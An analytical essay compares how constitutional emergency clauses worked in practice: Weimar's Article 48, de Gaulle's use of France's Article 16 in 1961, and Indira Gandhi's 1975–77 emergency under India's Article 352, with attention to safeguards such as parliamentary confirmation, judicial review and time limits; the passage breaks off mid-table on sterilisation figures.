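# Constitutional emergency clauses in practice: France 1961, India 1975–77 and Germany since 1968

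## What is an emergency clause, and what are its safeguards meant to do?

An emergency clause is a constitutional provision that gives the executive (a president, or a prime minister and cabinet) extra powers in a defined crisis, such as an invasion or an armed revolt. Governments have used such clauses to make law by decree, hold people without trial, censor newspapers, send soldiers to do police work and override regional authorities. The jurist Jörg Gerkrath's *Constitutional engineering of State of exception regimes within the European Union* finds that only three of the Union's 27 member states (Austria, Belgium and Denmark) lack one, and that even their constitutions offer some way to transfer lawmaking to the head of state or the government.

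Emergency clauses let a government act quickly in a crisis such as an invasion, when parliament may deliberate too slowly, but a government can use the same powers to escape the constitution for good. András Jakab's *German Constitutional Law and Doctrine on State of Emergency* describes the balance between effectiveness and the fear of abuse as the basic dilemma of the subject, and argues that emergency law should aim to secure the return to normal government. Drafters have usually granted the powers and tried to limit them with safeguards. Three clauses offer very different evidence on whether those safeguards change what governments do: France's Article 16, which Charles de Gaulle used in 1961; India's Article 352, under which Indira Gandhi's government ruled from 1975 to 1977; and the emergency constitution that West Germany adopted in 1968, which no German government has ever used for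 war.

### From trigger to aftermath

In theory, an emergency begins with a trigger, the condition that must exist before the executive may use the clause. Triggers are hard to write because, as Jakab observes, the drafter has to describe in advance a situation that is by definition abnormal. A narrow trigger, such as an armed attack on national territory, may not cover the crisis that occurs, while a broad one, such as a threat to public order, covers almost anything. Threats also raise the question of how probable the danger must be. The chance of a surprise war is never zero, so if any chance were enough, a country could live under emergency rule for ever.

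Invocation is the act that puts the clause into force. Depending on the constitution, it falls to a president, a cabinet or parliament itself. Formal invocation fixes a date and a stated reason, so that parliament has something definite to vote on and any time limit has a day to count from. Confirmation is a vote by which parliament approves an invocation or its continuation. Some constitutions require that vote before the powers begin, some within days or weeks afterwards, and some not at all.

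While the clause is in force, the government uses its new powers to take emergency measures, meaning decrees, orders and detentions. For the people subject to them, the gravest is often preventive detention, in which the state holds someone without trial to prevent a future act.

Revocation is the act of ending an emergency, whether by the president who began it, by parliament or by a new government after an election. An emergency, or a single measure, may also have a lapse date, on which it ends automatically unless renewed. Jakab attributes rules on ending emergencies to the worry that those in charge might "forget" to declare the emergency over.

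Some effects of an emergency usually remain after it formally ends. Decrees may stay in force, in which case the government has given up less power than its announcement suggests. Prisoners may still be serving sentences imposed during the emergency, and parliament may have amended the constitution while it lasted.

### Ordinary law, and no law at all

Governments can also draw extra powers from an ordinary act of parliament, which is called a statutory emergency. France has both constitutional and statutory emergency powers. Gerkrath lists Article 16 and the "state of siege" in Article 36 of the constitution, as well as a "state of emergency" (*état d'urgence*) under a 1955 statute. Germany between the wars also had both kinds. In late 1923 its parliament, the Reichstag, passed two Enabling Acts that temporarily handed lawmaking to the cabinet. According to the historian Matthew Stibbe,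 the centrist parties had concluded from the First World War that a temporary dictatorship on parliament's own terms was better than giving the military full powers.

An ordinary majority can loosen or extend an emergency statute, but a constitutional clause binds that majority too, which is partly why Gerkrath favours constitutional clauses. However, a clause with strict safeguards also gives a government a reason to look for a statute with lax ones, so one can conclude little from a clause's strictness without knowing what other powers the government could use.

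Governments may also act outside the law. Some states have no written emergency rules and rely on a doctrine of necessity, an unwritten principle that lets the government do whatever is needed in the crisis. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who is still central to most of the theoretical debate, went much further. He held that nobody can foresee emergencies or constrain them by law, and that liberal government will always have to yield to authoritarian rule when one comes. *Securing Democracy?* (Khakee, 2009), a comparison of European emergency rules, classifies more recent American writers by how far their views are from Schmitt's. Bruce Ackerman wants a detailed emergency constitution written in advance. Oren Gross would have officials act outside the law where they must and admit it publicly. Mark Tushnet doubts that institutions can control such powers at all and puts his hope in mobilised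 citizens.

If Schmitt is right, a government under pressure will ignore written safeguards whenever they get in its way. This is a prediction about how governments behave, so the record of actual governments can count against it.

### Abuse, and the safeguards against it

Abuse means using the clause when its trigger is absent, for a purpose other than restoring normal government, or beyond what the crisis needs. An abusive emergency may still be formally lawful. For example, a government facing a real armed revolt in one province might invoke the clause with the right signatures, win the vote of confirmation, and then detain the leaders of an opposition party in the capital, who had nothing to do with the revolt. If the clause permits preventive detention, the government may have broken no rule. It can follow the rules on signatures, votes and powers and still use those powers in ways the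 crisis does not justify. Vague wording makes such lawful abuse easier, since a president who may take any "necessary" measure is usually also the first judge of what is necessary. A loyal majority also makes it easier by passing whatever law the government lacks.

This makes abuse a matter of judgement, and fair-minded historians can disagree about what a particular crisis needed. The government's purpose is often easier to establish, because there are records of whom the police detained and what the decrees covered.

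The most important safeguards are confirmation by parliament, review by courts and time limits, and each addresses a different failure. Confirmation guards against an executive deciding alone that there is a crisis and repeatedly renewing that decision, because ministers have to give reasons in public and win a vote. Its weak point is that in most parliamentary systems the government already has the votes.

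Judicial review is a court's power to rule on whether an invocation or a measure is lawful. It guards against emergencies declared when the constitution's conditions have not been met, and against the unlawful treatment of individuals, for whom a parliamentary majority may have no sympathy. But a court can rule only when somebody brings a case, and it relies on the government to obey the ruling.

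Time limits are meant to prevent an emergency from outlasting its crisis simply because nobody in office has a reason to end it. If the emergency lapses on a set date, the government needs a majority to continue it, rather than its opponents needing one to stop it.

None of this shows that a safeguard had any effect. A safeguard held only if it was available at the time, somebody used it, and the executive then did something different from what it had been doing or had planned.

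In an invented example of the test, the president of a small republic invokes its emergency clause after riots, and the police detain 300 people. The constitution gives parliament 14 days to confirm the emergency, lets courts review detentions, and sets the emergency to lapse on day 60.

- On day 12 parliament confirms the emergency by 140 votes to 60, without conditions. Confirmation was available and parliament used it, but the president carried on exactly as before. It did not hold.
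- On day 20 a court finds the detention of a newspaper editor and 39 others unlawful. If the government frees them, judicial review held, though only for those 40 people. If the police rearrest them the next morning under a redrafted order, it did not.
- On day 45, with the streets quiet, the president revokes the emergency himself. The lapse date never came into play, so the time limit did not hold either.

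The last verdict may be unfair, because the president may have stopped on day 45 knowing he would lose a vote to renew on day 60. Safeguards can work by anticipation, and we would not see this effect unless minutes or memoirs revealed it. So "did not hold" means only that the safeguard had no visible effect. The test can also credit a vote wrongly, when a government changes course soon afterwards for its own reasons.

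### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Much of the modern thinking about safeguards goes back to Article 48 of the constitution of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that lasted from 1919 to 1933. The article had very few safeguards. In the English version that the legal scholar Paulina Starski quotes, it let the Reich president take "the measures necessary for the restoration of public safety and order" when these were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, freedom of opinion and freedom of assembly. The article provided for a further law to settle the details, but parliament never passed one.

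As a check, the chancellor or a minister had to countersign the president's decrees. The president also had to inform the Reichstag of his measures at once and withdraw them if a majority demanded it. But he did not need its confirmation, so a decree stood until a majority formed against it. Jakab adds that the constitution required no formal invocation, so it had no rule for ending an emergency, and that it set no time limit on the measures. Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag, with new elections to follow within 60 days. The Deutsches Historisches Museum points out in an exhibition catalogue that he could therefore fend off a parliamentary demand for repeal.

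The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 136 times between 1919 and 1925. Many of these uses concerned unrest from left and right. In October 1923 he sent troops into Saxony and Thuringia to remove Communists from the state governments. Others were economic, such as a decree of October 1922 against speculation in foreign currency, which stretched the idea of public safety and order considerably. His successor, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, used the article another 109 times from 1930 to 1932. Starski puts the total for the interwar years at more than 250. The count alone is a poor measure of the damage, since Ebert used the article more often than Hindenburg did in those three years, and the republic survived Ebert's presidency. Ebert generally acted in agreement with the cabinet and parliament, whereas Hindenburg's chancellors came to use the article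 because they had no agreement with parliament.

That change came in July 1930, when Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who governed without a majority, put a bill to cover the budget deficit before the Reichstag. Weimarer Republik's *July 1930* gives a day-by-day chronicle of what followed. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected the bill by 256 votes to 193, and Brüning had Hindenburg enact a modified version under Article 48. On 18 July the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag at once, and eight days later the government brought the law back, modified again, as a new decree. The safeguard failed the three-part test, because the Reichstag used its right to revoke and the emergency budget took effect anyway. It is also a plain case of abuse, since the emergency Brüning was responding to was a lost vote.

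The election that followed in September gave the Nazis and the Communists more seats and made a working majority harder to find. Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, an online index to the Reichstag's papers, lists three motions to repeal the new decree. They came from groups around the Communist Ernst Torgler, the Nazi Wilhelm Frick and the nationalist Alfred Hugenberg, who could agree on striking down a decree and could not conceivably have formed a government together. Rule by decree then crowded out legislation:

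| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Laws made under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

It is debatable how far Article 48 caused the collapse of the Weimar Republic. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* describes how habitual use of the clause weakened the Reichstag and public confidence, but does not present it as the only cause. Jakab sees the constant use of emergency powers as both a result and a source of the republic's instability. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's catalogue suggests that the clause contributed by removing the pressure on parties in parliament to agree, since decrees could be used instead.

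The courts offered little help. In 1924 Schmitt and another jurist, Erwin Jacobi, had argued before Germany's constitutional lawyers that Article 48 let the president depart from the constitution's own rule-of-law provisions to save its "political substance". *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010) reconstructs the dispute. The question became practical on 20 July 1932, when Chancellor Franz von Papen used a decree under Article 48 to dismiss the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. The Reichstag had been dissolved and could not act. The Prussian ministers took the matter to the State Court in Leipzig, as an article in the legal journal Justice recounts. According to Jakab, the court did not restore the Prussian government because the constitution's vague wording either did not allow it to or did not force it to. The Justice article explains that the court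 also lacked the full review powers of a constitutional court, and that, for Schmitt, the president was the guardian of the constitution and beyond judicial review altogether.

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 28 February, the day after a fire damaged the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended personal liberty, freedom of expression, assembly and the press, and the privacy of post and telephone. No Reichstag was sitting to revoke it, because elections were due on 5 March. The police used the decree to arrest Communists and other opponents. On 23 March the new Reichstag passed another Enabling Act, this time by the two-thirds majority required to change the constitution, which let the cabinet legislate without the Reichstag. Hitler never formally repealed the Weimar constitution. Thousands of his later decrees were based on the 28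 February decree, which let the dictatorship keep claiming a legal basis.

### Why France, India and West Germany

The drafters of the French constitution of 1958 knew Weimar's Article 48 and gave the president emergency powers in a similarly brief clause, but with more conditions. West Germany's legislators instead adopted long, detailed rules in 1968, which Starski describes as a deliberate counter-model to Weimar. Jakab's general explanation is that emergency rules tend to be more detailed where people have had more reason to fear abuse, though he concedes that France does not fit the pattern.

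France had one emergency under Article 16, which lasted about five months. India's 1975–77 emergency lasted 21 months, and parliament sat and courts heard cases throughout. Neither West Germany nor the united Germany has ever declared a state of defence, the condition in which its wartime powers apply.

Jakab compares Germany with Hungary and leaves out France and England, because he thinks comparing such different systems would show only that they differ. That is a fair objection to comparing the texts of the three constitutions in this report. The conduct of governments is easier to compare, because one can ask of both a French president and an Indian prime minister whether a safeguard was available, whether anyone used it, and what the executive then did. Three cases still cannot isolate the effect of any one rule, since both the crises and the constitutions differed. The German case is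 also hard to interpret, because a clause that no one has invoked may have deterred misuse, or the armed attack it was written for may never have come.

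## What did de Gaulle do with Article 16 in 1961?

Article 16 is part of France's 1958 constitution, which founded the Fifth Republic, and Charles de Gaulle is the only president who has used it. It requires two conditions to be met at the same time. Something must gravely and immediately threaten the Republic's institutions, France's independence or territory, or its ability to honour its international commitments. The regular functioning of the "constitutional public authorities", such as the government and parliament, must also be "interrupted". The president may then take the measures the circumstances require, including measures that would normally need a law.

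Before invoking Article 16, the president must consult the prime minister, the presidents of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council, a nine-member body that the same constitution created. Their advice does not bind him. He must address a message to the nation and consult the Council again about his measures, which must aim to get the public authorities working again as soon as possible. Parliament meets without being summoned, and the president may not dissolve the National Assembly, the lower house, while he holds the powers.

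Under Article 16 the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly the way Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag in July 1930, but the French drafters left out the Reichstag's right to have decrees withdrawn. Nothing in the article lets parliament revoke a measure or end the emergency, and the president never needs a vote of confirmation. According to Vie publique's official guide, *Les pouvoirs exceptionnels définis par l'article 16 de la Constitution*, the constitution sets no maximum duration either.

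### De Gaulle and June 1940

De Gaulle justified Article 16 by the defeat of 1940. He argued that Albert Lebrun, then president, had lacked the authority to keep a legal government going while the German army overran France. He also blamed parliament. *L'article 16 de la Constitution française* (Chevallier 1962) reprints a letter of 31 August 1961 in which he wrote that parliament's right to meet might spare it a repeat of its "scandalous absence" in June 1940. Parliament did meet the following month, and on 10 July it empowered Marshal Philippe Pétain to issue a new constitution, which began the Vichy dictatorship.

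The idea predated the defeat of 1940, since the jurist René Capitant, later one of de Gaulle's ministers, had proposed exceptional powers for the head of state in 1934 (Vie publique, 2022). *Du parlementarisme absolu au présidentialisme absolu*, by the legal historian Émilien Quinart (2026), describes how French governments had also ruled by decree long before then. In August 1914 parliament dispersed without voting the government any special powers, and for five months ministers issued decrees with no legal basis. One decree created three-judge courts martial that could order immediate execution. Parliament ratified almost all of the decrees in 1915. Between the wars it passed several laws delegating its powers to the cabinet, which made nearly all of France's legislation from 1938 to 1940. The 1958 constitution was new in giving such powers directly to the president, without a vote.

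A team of experts under Michel Debré, the justice minister, wrote the first draft of the constitution. According to the jurist André de Laubadère, in *La Constitution française de 1958*, later stages changed little in its treatment of the main institutions. One of those stages was review by a consultative committee of 39, two thirds of them members of parliament. The socialist journalist Oreste Rosenfeld (1961), in *De la Ve... à la dictature*, claims that the original Article 16 did not mention parliament. He says that in August 1958 de Gaulle added parliament's right to meet and the ban on dissolving it to calm a "timid protest" in the committee, and that he gave up no power by doing so because parliament still could not annul his decisions. Rosenfeld was a bitter opponent of de Gaulle, but if he is right about the sequence, de Gaulle gave a lofty reason in his 1961 letter for something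 he had conceded under mild pressure. Voters approved the whole constitution on 28 September 1958 by 31.1 million to 5.4 million.

### The putsch

Algeria was then legally part of France, and the French army had been fighting the independence movement there, the FLN, since 1954. De Gaulle had returned to power after people who wanted Algeria to stay French rose up in Algiers in May 1958. By 1961 he was moving towards Algerian self-determination, and some of the officers who had welcomed him felt betrayed.

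On the night of 21–22 April 1961, rebels led by the generals Challe, Salan, Jouhaud and Zeller seized Algiers. De Gaulle mocked the four as a "quarteron", or handful, of retired generals, a phrase quoted in *Un quarteron de généraux avant le putsch*, Theatrum Belli's review of a book by Zeller's son. The rebels detained a government minister and the highest civil and military officials in Algeria, issued orders on matters reserved to parliament and the government, and said openly that they meant to take power in the whole country.

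On 22 April de Gaulle and the prime minister signed decrees declaring a state of emergency throughout France under an ordinary statute of 1955. The same day, de Gaulle wrote to the Constitutional Council about possibly using Article 16. Chevallier infers from the decrees that nobody at first planned to use the article, but the date of the letter suggests that de Gaulle was preparing both at once. On 23 April the Council advised that the conditions were met, and de Gaulle met the prime minister and the presidents of the two houses. That evening he told the nation that he was invoking Article 16 and would take, "directly if need be", the measures he thought necessary. The formal decision had two short articles, the second of which covered only publication and entry into force.

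The revolt failed within days. Rosenfeld, writing on 6 May, dates the crisis from 22 to 26 April and credits its defeat to a mass mobilisation of workers and the resistance of conscripts in the army. De Gaulle later claimed that Article 16 had "worked effectively" in April, but the measures themselves seem unlikely to have done much. The government called up reservists under ordinary law, and de Gaulle needed no special powers to order everyone to bar the generals' way, as he did on 23 April. At most, invoking Article 16 may have shown waverers that the president was in charge.

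### Had anything been interrupted?

Few people disputed the threat. Even Tribune socialiste (1961), the opposition weekly for which Rosenfeld wrote, judged the rising much graver than the Algiers riots of January 1960. The second condition, that the work of the public authorities be interrupted, is harder to establish. The rebels had clearly interrupted it in Algeria by locking up the people who ran them, but in Paris the government was still meeting and issuing decrees. Parliament was between sessions on 23 April, although de Gaulle wrote in August that it had been sitting when he made his decision. Its spring session opened on 25 April, two days after he invoked Article 16. He sent it a message that day saying that the article should not alter its work of legislating and overseeing the government, except where his own emergency measures were concerned.

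One defence of the invocation is that the text does not say where the interruption has to be, or how complete. The rebels wanted Paris too, and a president who waited until his own government had stopped working might no longer have been able to use the clause. But this reading makes the second condition nearly redundant, because almost any threat grave enough to meet the first will disrupt some public authority somewhere. The drafters evidently meant to require more. The Constitutional Council loosened the wording in its advice, finding it enough that the authorities could not function "in a regular manner". Chevallier points out that this was unnecessary, since the Council could have found an interruption in Algeria.

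The narrower finding, that the interruption consisted of what the rebels were doing in Algiers, seems to me the best available answer. It implies that the interruption ended when they gave up. Chevallier, who is on the whole favourable to de Gaulle, accepts this, writing that once the insurgents had surrendered, nothing stood in the way of the normal functioning of the public authorities.

Chevallier nevertheless thinks that the president alone could judge whether the conditions were met. Article 5 makes the president responsible for ensuring that the constitution is respected, and Chevallier infers that the president's reading of Article 16 is authoritative, even though this makes him "judge and party". He concedes that the whole arrangement depends on one man's conscience and integrity. Rosenfeld describes the legal position in much the same way and calls it dictatorship.

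A state of emergency was already in force under ordinary law, and de Gaulle used Article 16 to avoid the parliamentary vote needed to extend it. Under a 1960 reform, the government could declare a state of emergency by itself, but only parliament could extend it beyond twelve days. Parliament was in session and would have had to vote by early May. De Gaulle's first measure under Article 16, on 24 April, extended the state of emergency "until further decision", so the vote never took place. There is little reason to think that he would have lost it.

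### Sixteen decisions

Chevallier lists sixteen general decisions that de Gaulle took under Article 16. Six date from 24–26 April, and the other ten from after the revolt collapsed.

| Subject | 24 to 26 April | From 27 April |
|---|---|---|
| State of emergency | Extension without a fixed end (24 April) | |
| Detention | Wider internment and house arrest; police custody raised from 5 to 15 days (both 24 April) | |
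| Courts and procedure | | High Military Tribunal (27 April); second military tribunal (3 May); special rules for criminal investigations (4 May) |
| Publications | | Power to ban writings that supported subversion (27 April) |
| Soldiers, police and officials | Disciplinary sanctions (24 April); status of those dismissed (25 April) | Removal of soldiers; faster army promotion (both 7 June); removal of police officers (8 June), extended to the end of the year (8 September) |
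| Judges posted in Algeria | Postings (26 April) | Further rules on the same subject (17 June) |
| Winding up | | Decision keeping several measures in force (29 September) |

The decision on internment widened an ordinance of October 1958 that allowed the authorities to confine people considered dangerous because they helped the Algerian rebels. De Gaulle extended it to anyone who took part in or encouraged a "subversive enterprise". The new wording could subject many people besides mutinous officers to preventive detention. The longer police custody applied generally, so the police could hold a suspect for fifteen days instead of the normal maximum of five.

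The High Military Tribunal was to try the leaders and accomplices of crimes against state security and army discipline committed "in relation to the events in Algeria". A second tribunal, created six days later, was for defendants whom the authorities did not send to the first. It could try offences committed at any time up to the end of the emergency, including future ones. Rosenfeld complained that the special procedure was accelerated and allowed no appeal. The decision of 4 May set special rules for investigating crimes "of every kind" connected with events in Algeria.

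Dismissals began at once. On 24 April the official gazette published the first four decisions along with a decree removing generals and senior officers from their posts, and four more such decrees followed on 5 May. Decisions in June let the government put soldiers and police officers on special leave and strike them off the rolls. Another decision, made the same day as the one on soldiers, let the army promote men with only half the usual length of service. Chevallier gives no totals for the people tried, interned or dismissed, so the list shows what de Gaulle allowed the authorities to do but not how much they did.

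### A narrow use that went on too long

The strongest point in de Gaulle's favour is that he did not use Article 16 to reorganise the government of Algeria or settle other disputed policies, although he held both executive and legislative power for five months in the middle of a war that divided the country. Chevallier finds that every decision dealt strictly with the consequences of the putsch, and that the government used ordinary law where it could, for example to call up reservists. De Gaulle said on 2 October that he had kept the power within a narrow field.

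I think this is mostly right, though I have some doubt about June. Faster promotion may have helped fill the places of dismissed officers, but it was also a way of reshaping the army, and parliament was sitting and could have passed a law. The same goes for the police decision. Both measures cited the circumstances that had justified invoking Article 16, which were by then six weeks old.

Rosenfeld goes further and argues that the government never needed Article 16. It had already used existing laws to prosecute FLN members, their French supporters, young men who refused to fight in Algeria and conscientious objectors. In his view, it lacked the will to use the same laws against officers and supporters of French Algeria, many of whom had helped bring de Gaulle to power. His argument is persuasive for the weeks after 25 April, when parliament could have granted any missing powers. It is weaker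 for the weekend of the putsch, when ministers did not know how many units would join the generals. Rosenfeld also feared that the government would use the measures against the left. Their wording would have allowed this, but none of the sixteen decisions expressly targeted the left, and the dictatorship he expected did not follow.

The length of the emergency is much harder to defend. For almost twelve weeks, from 17 June to 8 September, de Gaulle issued no general decision under Article 16, and the one he issued on 8 September only prolonged an earlier measure. In his letter of 31 August he described the situation on 22 July, when parliament went into recess, as "much less tense". He also objected to parliament's plan to return in September and discuss farming, because no pressing national danger required it. He did not apply the same test to his own emergency powers, which he kept until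 29 September. By then, deputies had tried and failed to bring a motion of censure against the government.

Chevallier calls the emergency abnormally prolonged and offers two possible explanations: the terrorism that nearly killed de Gaulle that year, and the Council's loose reading of "interrupted", which might cover a latent terrorist threat. The assassination campaign was serious, but the police and courts could have fought it under the state of emergency and ordinary law, and the special tribunals could have finished their cases without Article 16 in force. By the summer, de Gaulle therefore held more power than the crisis required. This was a form of abuse, though a fairly mild one given how little he did with his powers.

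François Mitterrand, who later became president, saw the episode as part of a pattern. His 1964 polemic *Le coup d'Etat permanent*, republished as Mitterrand (1984), attacks the special courts, including the High Military Tribunal, and accuses de Gaulle of betraying the 1958 promise that the president would be an arbiter. He made the wider charge in the National Assembly on 24 April 1964, when he called the Fifth Republic a regime "of authority and irresponsibility", meaning that its real ruler answered to nobody in parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Journal officiel de la République française*, 1964). That speech was mainly about control of nuclear weapons and the weakness of the prime minister and did not discuss Article 16, so it is poor evidence about 1961. The attack on the courts bears more directly on 1961, since de Gaulle had created them by his own decision and kept them going after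 the emergency ended.

Chevallier concludes that de Gaulle's reading of Article 16 was valid given the text, the spirit of the constitution and the presence of that particular president, despite the insufficient time limit. This is a better defence of de Gaulle than of the clause, as Chevallier half concedes when he asks what René Coty, de Gaulle's predecessor, or Jules Grévy, a president of the 1880s who had promised never to oppose the national will, would have made of the same article.

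## What did Indira Gandhi's government do under Article 352 from 1975 to 1977?

India's Article 352 included the vote of confirmation that France's Article 16 lacked, but its trigger was much looser. As it stood in 1975, the article let the president proclaim an emergency if he was "satisfied" that war, external aggression or "internal disturbance" gravely threatened the security of India or any part of it. An "imminent danger" of disturbance was enough, and the work of government did not need to have been interrupted.

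Both houses of parliament had to approve a proclamation within two months, or it lapsed. According to The Leaflet, an Indian legal magazine, a simple majority was enough, and the emergency could then continue without periodic review.

While a proclamation was in force, the central government could direct the states, and parliament could legislate on matters normally reserved to them, such as policing and public health. Article 358 lifted the protection of Article 19, which guarantees the freedoms of speech, assembly, association and movement. Article 359 let the president suspend the right to go to court to enforce the other fundamental rights he named, so a prisoner could still have a legal right to liberty but be unable to enforce it.

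### The quarrel of 1949

The Constituent Assembly of India, which wrote the country's constitution, debated these articles in August 1949. B. R. Ambedkar, who steered the draft through, described the proposed emergency clause as "virtually the old article", according to the *Constituent Assembly Debates*. He had cut the time allowed for parliament's approval from six months to two and replaced "war or domestic violence" with "war or external aggression, or internal disturbance". He explained that the old wording might leave out aggression that fell short of war. That was a good reason to add "external aggression", but it did not explain the change from "violence" to "disturbance", which was the one that mattered in 1975.

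K. T. Shah objected to it at once, warning that disturbance could be defined "according to the mood of the moment", especially when an election was near. He also complained that the draft let the two houses approve a proclamation but gave them no express power to reject one. P. S. Deshmukh added that ministers might declare an emergency just before an election to "choke off the other party".

H. V. Kamath made the longest speech against the draft. He argued that the emergency provisions of the Weimar constitution had helped Hitler to power, and that India's were "far more drastic". The comparison was unfair in one respect, because the Indian draft required a vote of confirmation and Weimar's Article 48 did not. But the Indian draft let the president bar the courts from enforcing any fundamental right, while Article 48 covered only a listed few.

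Kamath wanted Article 352 to state that the president could act only on the advice of his council of ministers. He feared a president with a "lust for power" who would ignore the cabinet. Shibban Lal Saksena answered that convention would prevent this, and another member called out that the requirement was "implicit". When the same question arose earlier over the president's power to issue ordinances, Ambedkar said the Drafting Committee would look into it. Kamath complained that nothing had come of this, and his proposed wording never entered the article.

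On 4 August the Constituent Assembly of India (1949) debated the draft of Article 359. Saksena, who had defended the proclamation clause, wanted this article deleted. He recalled that even in 1942, when the British jailed him and other nationalists, prisoners could petition a high court for habeas corpus, which requires the authorities to justify a detention. Kamath asked that each order specify the rights it suspended and go to parliament for approval, while H. N. Kunzru proposed limiting the power to five articles. As Kunzru understood him, Ambedkar did not want formalities to hamper the state while it restored order. The final text required the president to name the suspended rights in his order, as Kamath had asked, but did not require parliament to approve it.

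The drafters hoped that Article 356, which lets the central government take over a state, would remain a "dead letter", and they were not referring to Article 352 (Sagar, *Emergency Powers*, 2016).

### The Allahabad judgment

By 1975 Indira Gandhi, prime minister since 1966, faced protests over unemployment, inflation and corruption. Their best-known leader was Jayaprakash Narayan, a veteran of the independence movement. But the immediate threat to her position came from a court in Allahabad.

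Raj Narain, a socialist, lost to Indira Gandhi in Rae Bareli in 1971 by 71,499 votes to 183,309 and challenged the result. On 12 June 1975 Justice Jagmohanlal Sinha declared her election void and barred her from elected office for six years. *Fifty Years Of The Emergency* (Bhatt 2025), a legal essay, explains that Sinha ruled against her because Yashpal Kapur, a government official, had worked on her campaign from 7 to 24 January 1971, before his resignation formally took effect on 25 January, and because state officials had built platforms and supplied power for loudspeakers at her rallies. Sinha rejected the more serious charges, including claims that her agents had given voters liquor and clothing. The ban could have ended her career, although the offences were fairly minor.

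Gandhi appealed to the Supreme Court, where V. R. Krishna Iyer was sitting alone during the summer recess. According to Bhatt, the law minister asked to see him privately about the case and Iyer refused. On 24 June he granted a conditional stay that let Gandhi remain prime minister with her powers intact and attend parliament, but not vote there. She had wanted an unconditional stay, and the opposition was preparing a national campaign to force her out. At a rally in Delhi on the evening of 25 June, Narayan called for her resignation and urged the police and the army not to obey illegal orders.

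### The night of 25 June

Much of what is known about that night comes from the Shah Commission, an inquiry that the next government set up under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice. The columnist Jit (1978) summarised its first report about six weeks before the government presented it to parliament. He plainly loathed Gandhi and accused her of wanting to become "Empress of India", so his account is more useful for times and names than for its descriptions of people and events.

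Gandhi went to see the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, on 25 June without consulting her cabinet. By Jit's account, her additional private secretary, R. K. Dhawan, later took him the proclamation, and Ahmed signed it at around 11.30 p.m. The president's secretary, Balachandran, had advised him to sign only if the council of ministers recommended it. The cabinet secretary, the home secretary and Gandhi's principal aide, P. N. Dhar, knew nothing about the plan. At about 4.30 a.m. someone woke the cabinet secretary and told him to call a 6 a.m. meeting, where ministers approved the proclamation Ahmed had already signed. Gandhi announced the emergency on the radio at 8 a.m.

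Gandhi justified leaving out the cabinet by citing Rule 12 of the government's business rules, which let the prime minister permit a departure from normal procedure. She also said there had been no time for a meeting, which is hard to believe, since ministers could meet at an hour's notice. Shah found that she had ample time to consult them. Jit also reports that a schedule to the same rules required a proclamation of emergency to go to the cabinet.

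Kamath's amendment might have helped, although he had feared a president who ignored the ministers, not one who, like Ahmed, did what the prime minister asked while the other ministers were left out. Without it, Balachandran had to rely on Article 74, the constitution's general provision for a council of ministers to "aid and advise" the president. An explicit rule in Article 352 would have given Ahmed a clearer reason to refuse, but he had already disregarded his secretary's advice and might have disregarded the rule too.

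### Detention and censorship

The arrests began that night, and by morning, according to Bhatt, the police had detained Narayan, other prominent opposition leaders and more than 670 other opponents. On 27 June the president used Article 359 to bar people from going to court to enforce their rights to equality before the law, to life and liberty, and to the constitutional protections for detainees. In April 1976 the Supreme Court upheld the government's position on detentions.

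The government's main instrument was the Maintenance of Internal Security Act of 1971 (MISA), which allowed preventive detention. In April 1977 the new home minister, Charan Singh, told the Lok Sabha (1977), the lower house of parliament, that the authorities had held 34,630 people under MISA between 25 June 1975 and 19 March 1977. This is close to the Shah Commission's figure of almost 35,000. In 28,386 of the 34,630 cases, about four in five, the authorities used section 16A, added during the emergency, which let them withhold the grounds for detention from the detainee.

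Singh said that all 28,386 had been released when the emergency was revoked on 21 March 1977. This is hard to reconcile with the common claim that Gandhi freed all political prisoners when she called an election in January. It at least suggests that many detentions lasted until the emergency ended.

The government also arrested people under the Defence and Internal Security of India Rules. Republic World (2023) gives the commission's total for MISA and the rules as nearly 111,000, which implies about 76,000 arrests under the rules. Republic World describes all of them as preventive detention, but the rules also created offences for which the police could arrest people in the usual way, so the larger number covers a broader category than the MISA figure. When Singh spoke in April 1977, the home ministry was still collecting the states' figures for arrests under the rules.

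Press censorship began on 26 June. Editors had to submit news, editorials and photographs for clearance, and from 5 July the censors also screened telex messages sent by foreign correspondents. According to the Press Information Bureau's *The Emergency in India* (2025), an Indian government factsheet, the authorities cut off power to newspaper offices in Delhi while they set up the censorship system. They later sorted newspapers into "friendly", "neutral" and "hostile", and censored reports of parliamentary and court proceedings. In February 1976 the government merged the country's four main news agencies into one. It also abolished the Press Council, the official watchdog for the press.

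The commission found that some orders went beyond even the emergency rule the censors relied on. These orders forbade editors to leave their editorial columns blank in protest or to fill them with quotations from Mahatma Gandhi or the poet Rabindranath Tagore. RSS Chennai's *Shah Commission Report during Emergency* (2019) reproduces the commission's passage on this. The RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation that Indira Gandhi's government banned during the emergency, is not a neutral source, but it cites the commission's report by paragraph.

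The Bureau also has a political interest in the subject. It works for a BJP-led government, and its list of those arrested under MISA includes A. B. Vajpayee and L. K. Advani, who later led that party. This does not make its numbers wrong, but its presentation needs careful reading. Under the heading of detentions, for example, it reports 220,146 prisoners in jails built for 183,369. That count dates from 1 January 1975, almost six months before the emergency, so it shows only that the jails were overcrowded before the mass arrests began.

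The government also retired 25,962 government and public-sector employees early. This affected nearly as many people as section 16A did, though much less severely.

### Sterilisation and demolition

The emergency reached many more people through the campaign to limit population growth. The central government set each state a target for sterilisations. Several states refused rations, housing, jobs, health care or loans to people who had more than two or three children and would not have the operation. Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, gives the commission's figures for every state, including these:

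| State or territory | Sterilisations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 |
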